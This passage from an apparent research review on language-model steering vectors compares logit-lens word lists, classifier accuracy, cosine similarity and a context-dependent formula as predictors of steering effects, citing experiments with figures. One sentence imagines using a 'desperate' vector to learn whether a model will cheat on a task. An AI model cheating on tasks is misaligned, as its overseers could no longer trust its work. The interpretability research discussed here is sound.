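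Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, directly tested whether word scores predict steering. The main experiment used 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each set, Billa computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts with one answer from the average on prompts with the other, the target answer. Billa then added this direction to the model's activations on the non-target prompts and measured how much the target answer's probability rose.

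The target token's score under the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with this rise, depending on the model. Some of the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Concept | Rank of target token among about 256,000 | Largest rise in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metal or wood | 1 | 0.167 |
| Solid or liquid | 1 | 0.146 |
| Singular or plural | 1 | 0.050 |
| Europe or Asia | 3 | 0.198 |
| Even or odd | 15,198 | 0.006 |
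| Natural or artificial | 220,916 | 0.000 |

The word list separates directions that steer at all from directions that don't, but it is less informative about how strongly a direction steers. It ranks the target first for three of the directions that steer, though their effects differ by a factor of three.

Billa also projected whole activations, without extracting a direction, and counted how often the correct answer ranked first. This measure predicted steering even better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Part of that correlation comes from the many concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts for which the lens was right more than 10% of the time, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Each of these figures comes from only 9 to 14 concepts. The measure also failed for "even or odd", where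 the correct answer ranked first in 27% of the activations but the direction barely promoted the target token. In that case, projecting the direction itself predicted steering better.

These correlations are strong, but they compare two nearly identical quantities. A word score estimates how much a direction directly raises a token's logit, and Billa measures how much that token's probability rises. Someone who steers with "desperate" usually wants to know whether the model will cheat on a task, and the probability of the word "desperate" is weak evidence of that. Billa also tested one broader behaviour, refusing harmful requests, but forecast the effect from how well the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts rather than from its word scores.

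The logit lens can help choose the layer at which to steer. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a "Paris" direction at layer 22 of 26 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, where the logit lens never gave the right answer, had no effect. Billa therefore recommends steering where the logit lens is most accurate, usually in the last quarter of the model. For four of five other kinds of prompts, such as arithmetic and analogies, this method identified the best layer or one almost as good. The tuned lens did so for only one.

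Scherbakov and colleagues steered successfully much earlier in the network. They had a language model judge how clearly several-sentence answers expressed a concept, and the best layers in their three models were 19 of 36, 14 of 32 and 22 of 42. They tested only layers around the middle, so later ones might have worked as well. But steering doesn't need a layer where the logit lens already gives the right answer. They also predicted the best layer to within one in all three models, without using any words, from how much each attention and feedforward component adds along the direction while the model reads the original stories.

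The difference is likely because a late vector can raise the score of "Paris" directly, while changing the attitude of a whole answer may require the later layers to compute what that attitude implies for each sentence.

### Readable lists that overstate the effect

A coherent word list can describe the input a direction responds to instead of the output it causes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an example in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2. The top five tokens for one feature at layer 8 are all spellings of "primary", and the feature is also most active on that word. When they added the feature at medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. At high strength it kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so a trace of the input word could produce such a list.

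A feature at layer 22 promotes five forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl whose hair was a mess. Both features look equally good judging by their word lists alone.

To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues add each feature strongly while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether a token from the feature's list becomes likely. This takes one model run per feature. In the first half of the network, most features scored near zero on this test, but their lists often matched the words that activated them. The pattern reversed in the last third of the network.

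Keeping only features with high scores raised the average number of listed tokens per steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This result is partly circular, because the selection and the outcome use the same tokens. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text, is a more independent test. On AxBench, the selection raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07, so prompting controlled the output much better than steering with even the selected features.

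Steering can also make a model use more of a concept's words without improving its answers much. For each of 20 concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues picked the 20 words that most distinguished stories about the concept from stories about its opposite. They measured how often Qwen3-8B used these words at three steering strengths, given as fractions of the residual stream's usual length. The score for the answers combines a judge's ratings of how well they express the concept, how relevant they are and how fluent they are, on a scale from 0 to 2.

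| Steering strength | Share of concept words | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

Doubling the steering strength from 0.25 to 0.5 added many more concept words to the output but hardly changed the steering score. Across the 20 concepts, the increase in concept words had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the score. With so few concepts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. The words came from the stories and not from the logit lens, so this is only indirect evidence about word lists, but it suggests that counting concept words in the output is a poor substitute for reading it.

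### Steering without readable words

Some vectors steer well even though their word lists look wrong. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model interrupts itself, often with "Wait", and tries another approach. They compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

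They gave the base model reasoning texts written by the reasoning model and recorded its activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the average over the texts gave a vector, which they then added to the reasoning model. It began to write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector had a clearly larger effect than random noise or vectors for other steps of reasoning. (Noise had some effect too, which is a good reason to include it as a baseline.)

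Under the logit lens, this vector does not noticeably promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do, but they steer less well, so choosing the layer with the most convincing word list would have produced a worse steering vector. The change of coordinates between layers could explain the missing words, and a J-lens might recover them. Ward and colleagues instead suggest that the vector represents something more abstract, which the reasoning model has learned to use as a cue for backtracking.

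The base model never learned this. Adding the vector to it caused no backtracking, and neither did adding one extracted from the reasoning model, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The vector is also a poor detector, since it is active at many positions where no backtracking follows. It does steer the reasoning model well, even though the logit lens doesn't show the expected words.

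Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found similar cases on a larger scale, testing function vectors for 12 tasks in six models. A function vector is the model's activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, minus its activations on prompts without examples. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Even vectors that made the model answer correctly more than 90% of the time had incoherent word lists.

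This makes sense for a task such as opposites. The vector has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", so no short list of words would describe its effect. Many concepts in AI safety may be more like opposites than like "Paris". The honest answer might be "yes" to one question and "no" to another, so a vector that makes a model more honest need not promote either word.

Nadaf also checked whether the logit lens could find the right answer in the model's unsteered activations at any layer. The thresholds for success were low. Steering had to exceed 10% accuracy, and the lens had to rank the right answer in its top ten more than 10% of the time. The two tests agreed in 59 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in ten, and only the lens in three. Billa advises against difference-in-means steering if the lens finds the right answer less than 5% of the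 time at every layer. Nadaf's ten cases where only steering succeeded suggest that a rule like this would reject some vectors that work.

A version of the tuned lens closed almost none of these gaps, and Nadaf concludes that differences in coordinates don't explain them. That conclusion is too strong because this version could only rescale and shift each dimension separately. It could not correct for layers that move information between dimensions. A small non-linear network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so at least some of the apparently missing information was present.

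The model's existing ability did predict steering in this study, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 between accuracy on plain prompts without steering and accuracy under steering. For example, the vector for naming a word's broader category worked 90% of the time in Gemma's base model and 9% of the time in Llama's. Examining the vector alone would not show whether the model can do the task.

### Accurate detectors that fail on new text

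High accuracy can be as misleading as a coherent word list. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion even when the character doesn't show it. They generated dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated, and trained a linear classifier to tell 15 emotions apart. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing.

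Sofroniew and colleagues then searched natural documents for the passages that activated the classifier's directions most. Even these passages activated the directions very weakly and had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues, which the held-out dialogues would share. They print the classifier's promoted tokens beside the passages, but they rejected the classifier because of the passages.

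Scherbakov and colleagues ran a similar search for all 1,036 of their concepts, with better results. From 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side of each concept. A language model then judged whether the parts that most activated the direction expressed the concept. In 49% to 54% of the texts, at least one part clearly expressed it, and every concept had a confirmed example in each of three models.

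The judge was told which concept to look for, which probably made it confirm more examples. The figure of one half should also be compared with results for random directions or other concepts' directions. Still, this is a much stronger test than sorting more stories from the same collection. Comparing each direction's number of confirmed examples with the quality of its word list would show directly whether the list predicts detection.

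Detection by a trained classifier is also a weak guide to steering. Billa's classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including the first. For prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the difference-in-means direction from the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. With 2,304 dimensions, a classifier can find some difference between almost any two groups of prompts, whether or not later layers use it. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness were similar.

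### Cosine similarity and behaviour

Two directions with a high cosine similarity probably have similar effects at the same layer of the same model, because nearly identical inputs usually give nearly identical outputs. The more interesting questions are how well moderate cosines predict behaviour and whether a low cosine means the effects differ.

To test whether cosine similarity predicts transfer, Nadaf wrote eight differently worded templates for each task, then extracted a function vector with one template and tested it on another, for every ordered pair. An earlier, smaller study had found, surprisingly, that vectors with more similar directions transferred less well (a correlation of −0.57). With four times as many tasks, the correlation was between −0.20 and 0.13, so the earlier result was probably an accident of the three tasks it used. After accounting for the task, the cosine explained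 at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in transfer. For the tasks that worked best, nearly all pairs transferred well, so there was little variation for the cosine to predict.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors from seven types of prompt on 36 sets of two-choice questions. All seven types worked on average, and none was clearly best. According to Nadaf, the vectors had comparable effects even though they pointed in different directions. Nadaf also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all caused the same behaviour.

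*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each of its vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. If the original vector also has length 1, its cosine with the sum is only 0.71. Yet steering with the sum had nearly the same effect as steering with the original, with an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect.

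This result is easier to explain than the one for the 800 vectors, because most random directions do very little to a model's output. Adding one to a vector lowers its cosine with the original but barely changes its effect. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.71 can therefore have nearly identical effects, though this doesn't show that two unrelated concept directions would steer alike. A low cosine is weak evidence that two vectors do different things, and finding out requires steering with both.

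### Why the effect depends on the context

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula that explains many of these failures. Suppose a model is partway through a text and its next-token probabilities are p. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the logits in this particular context. (The J-lens uses an average over many contexts.) Adding a small vector v then changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by approximately

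σₚ(Jv) · σₚ(r) · corrₚ(r, Jv)

where σₚ is a standard deviation and corrₚ a correlation, both weighted by the probabilities p. The three factors are:

- Capacity, σₚ(Jv), measures how much the vector changes the logits of plausible tokens relative to one another.
- Responsiveness, σₚ(r), depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. If their total probability is P, it equals √(P(1 − P)).
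- Alignment, corrₚ(r, Jv), measures whether the vector favours the concept's tokens over the other plausible ones.

The logit lens roughly estimates alignment, using W_U in place of J and weighting every token equally. It does not measure p, which affects responsiveness. Responsiveness is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have a total probability of 50%, but only about 0.03 when they have 0.1%. If the other two factors stay the same, the same vector has about one sixteenth of the effect at the lower probability.

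Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models, using difference-in-means vectors in 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, the vector could suppress its own concept. When the steered text remained fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely. So the "desperate" vector may promote "bankrupt" but will rarely make the model write it where it would be out of place.

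The effect also depends on where in a text the vector is added. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a "green" vector would have the same word list at the word "green" as at the last word, but adding it at "green" had 3.2 times as large a predicted effect on the answer. The last word had more than three times the capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

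Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for promoting each concept in a given context, then compared these directions across contexts. In early layers, the best directions for one concept were almost at right angles to each other. In most models, their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. Moving a direction from one context to another preserved at most 40% of its alignment. It is therefore normal for two directions that promote the same concept to have a low cosine similarity, at least when each is the best for a single context.

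Capacity gives a practical way to make detectors steer better. The output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 effective dimensions of the residual stream, depending on the model. When Shafran and Geva restricted a classifier to the most sensitive directions, its median steering score improved by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while its detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted classifiers often steered about as well as the plain difference in means. Classifier directions therefore seem to steer badly largely because they include components that help sort texts but have little effect on the output.

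### One vector for four tasks

The formula applies to small changes, so it doesn't predict whether a vector will keep the same effect as it gets longer. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that the effect can change. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four lengths. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

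This is a serious problem for predicting a vector's effect from its direction. Making a vector longer doesn't change the order of its word list or any of its cosines. Hewitt's four tasks therefore share one word list and one set of neighbours, and the list cannot match all four tasks unless they involve the same words. A corrected lens such as the J-lens doesn't help, because it multiplies the vector by the same matrix whatever the vector's length. In the second experiment, the sum of the two vectors does neither task, yet if the vectors are equally long and at right angles, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them.

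Hewitt's experiment shows that a vector's task can change with its length, but not that this is common among ordinary concept directions. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, and an optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers may find vectors that nobody would get by averaging stories. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider a difference in means more natural than a trained vector, especially since trained vectors steer better. But the objection doesn't depend on which is more natural, because averaging stories about desperation doesn't select for this behaviour.

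Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be linear. The evidence for ordinary vectors is fairly reassuring. Scherbakov and colleagues steered three models both towards and away from 1,035 concepts, and increasing the strength from 0.1 to 0.5 made the intended concept more prominent. At the best settings, the average steering score was between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2. The scores would probably be much lower if vectors often switched to unrelated tasks within this range of strengths.

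Even so, the effect of an ordinary vector does not simply grow with its strength. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards the opposite of each concept at a strength of 0.5, 47% of its responses became highly repetitive, and the improvement over unsteered text was smaller than at 0.25. The backtracking vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Averages can also hide failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples.

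Most steering experiments would also miss the behaviour Hewitt describes, because their judges look only for the intended concept. A better test would steer with ordinary difference-in-means vectors at many strengths and ask a judge who doesn't know the label to describe how the text has changed. If the description for "desperate" stays roughly the same until the text becomes incoherent, it is reasonable to treat the vector as a single concept over that range. If the description changes from desperation to something else, the label is correct only for some strengths, and neither the word list nor the cosines would reveal that.
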